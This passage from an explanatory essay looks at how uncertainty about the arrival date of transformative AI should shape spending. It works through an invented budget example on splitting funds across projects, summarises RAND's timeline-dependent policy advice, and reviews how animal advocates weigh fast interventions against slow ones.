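Ord would also keep some projects that need five or more years, because they can grow. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and over 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told him about a new field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Most new organisations and research fields never grow like these famous successes, but they show that a slow project's best outcome can be large enough to make up for a good chance of finishing too late, as Ord argued about writing another book.

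### When a mix beats the best single project

Uncertainty about the date is not by itself a reason to spread money across several projects. An example with invented numbers shows why. A government has one budget and three options: an emergency system for shutting down today's AI data centres, a scheme to train officials to evaluate AI, and a constitutional limit on who may command the army's AI systems. The table shows the benefit, in points, of spending the whole budget on each option.

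| Project | AI in 2028 (30% likely) | AI in 2035 (40%) | AI in 2050 (30%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown system | 80 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Training officials | 20 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Constitutional limit | 0 | 35 | 120 | 50 |

If the government planned only for 2035, the most likely date, it would train officials and expect 40 points. The constitutional limit is a better choice because it does so much good if AI comes late.

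If doubling the money always doubled the benefit, the government should spend everything on the constitutional limit, because moving money there from either of the other two projects would always raise the total. An equal split would give 40 points, the average of the three projects.

Splitting the budget becomes better than funding a single project when returns diminish. The first experts hired for a project usually do the most important work, and later spending achieves less. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a quarter of the budget achieves half the benefit of the full budget. The best split then gives each project a share proportional to the square of its expected benefit if fully funded: 18% to the shutdown system, 32% to training and 50% to the constitutional limit. This split has an expected benefit of about 71 points, compared with 50 from funding the limit alone.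 An equal split achieves 69, so the government loses little by being somewhat wrong about the probabilities.

The best mix also produces at least 45 points whichever date is right, while the constitutional limit alone achieves nothing if AI arrives in 2028. A government that wanted to avoid the worst result might choose a mix for this reason even if returns didn't diminish.

The right division of effort changes as each possible date passes. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the other two dates become 57% and 43% likely. The shutdown system's share of any new budget should then fall from 18% to about 1%.

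All of this applies to society's total effort. A small foundation can reasonably put all its money into one project that other funders have neglected. That is why Ord can urge governments to prepare more for early arrival and AI safety specialists to keep more slow projects.

### Policies for every date and policies for one

Some policies are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists several, including technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination. These would stay useful even if a different technology replaced today's language models.

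Other policies depend on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if AI arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives late. RAND's researchers want governments to state such assumptions openly and to decide in advance what evidence would change them. For example, a government counting on a late date should reconsider if AI began doing more than half of AI research.

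They recommend different planning dates for different kinds of policy:

- **Security.** Governments should assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because being unprepared for a dangerous model would cost far more than building a testing laboratory too soon.
- **Research and infrastructure.** Support should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
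- **Jobs.** Payments and retraining can wait for measurable effects, but governments need to start building the systems that deliver them now, because that takes years.

Preparing too early also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research projects they prevent. A planner who compares every expense with a possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The advice to assume an early date is therefore stronger for something like a testing laboratory, which has a limited cost and does little harm if AI arrives late, than for a rule that would block many useful products.

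RAND's researchers also admit that many of their recommended investments might not mature in time on the shortest timelines. These investments are useful only on dates far enough away for the work to be finished. For example, a government that needs four years to recruit and train a team of AI testers gains little from it if transformative AI arrives in three.

### Stunning machines or cultivated meat?

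Animal advocates face the same choice. AI might make meat grown from cells cheap, which could end factory farming, or make factory farms more efficient and more widespread. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), a funder of alternatives to meat, is about 70% confident that charitable funders outside catastrophic risk should prepare more for AGI.

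Animal advocates' projects differ greatly in how soon they could help animals. In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, forum writer Hazo estimates how long each could take.

| Measure | When animals benefit |
|---|---|
| Stunning machine in a slaughterhouse or on a shrimp boat | As soon as it is running |
| Lower demand for beef | After up to 18 to 22 months, since farmers are already raising the cattle |
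| Cage-free housing for hens | After months or years of building work |
| Slower-growing breeds of chicken | Possibly after several years, because breeders must expand three earlier generations first |
| Cultivated meat | Probably too late on short timelines |

A reader's example in the comments shows how the choice between two measures can depend on when farming ends. One measure saves five animals a year for 10 years, and the other saves four a year for as long as farming lasts. If farming ends in 10 years, the first saves 50 animals and the second saves 40. If it ends in 20 years, the first still saves 50, but the second saves 80.

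This example also shows the danger of planning for a single date. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reported, the most likely year and the median are both less than ten years away. If AI's arrival ended farming, the first measure would save more animals on either date. But the second would save over a tenth more on average across the whole forecast, even if arrivals more than 25 years away were counted as exactly 25 years away. This is because the forecast gives about a one-in-four chance that AI will take more than ten years to arrive, in which case the second measure would save many more animals.

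In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025), Jamie Harris considers several responses, from seeking immediate results to building up money and skills for later. Harris thinks seeking quick results is reasonable for advocates who doubt they can influence anything after AI arrives, but is least optimistic about this option. Neglecting slower work would make it less likely that factory farming is nearly gone when AI arrives, and Harris thinks nearly ending it by then matters far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years.

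One alternative is to prevent a possible European ban on cultivated meat. A ban could last for decades, so opposing it would become much more valuable if AI made cultivated meat cheap. Harris also accepts that an organisation unusually good at slow work could bet on transformative AI arriving late while others bet on it arriving early, but guesses that few organisations are in that position.

The forum post *On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* (2026) argues against searching for measures that do well in every future. Such measures probably don't exist because possible futures with AI differ so much, and advocates who insist on finding them will be tempted to invent reasons why their favourite project always helps. The post recommends focusing on a few scenarios that forecasters consider plausible and in which it is clear what to do, and ignoring the others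 even if they are likely. The value of working on a scenario is its probability multiplied by how much advocates can change it, so effort spent on a scenario they can't change is wasted.

The argument is more convincing for animal advocacy than for RAND's examples. Better testing of AI would help a government in most futures, while even a successful animal campaign can backfire. For instance, people who start to care more about animals often eat more of the smaller ones, and replacing beef with chicken kills many more animals for the same amount of meat.

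The post also advises advocates to decide in advance which signs of an AI slowdown would change their plans. Watching for signs of a speed-up is less useful, according to the post, because a warning that AI was less than a year away would leave advocates little time to change course. Governments could make more use of such a warning, since some of their measures, such as the export restrictions on Anthropic's models, take effect almost immediately.
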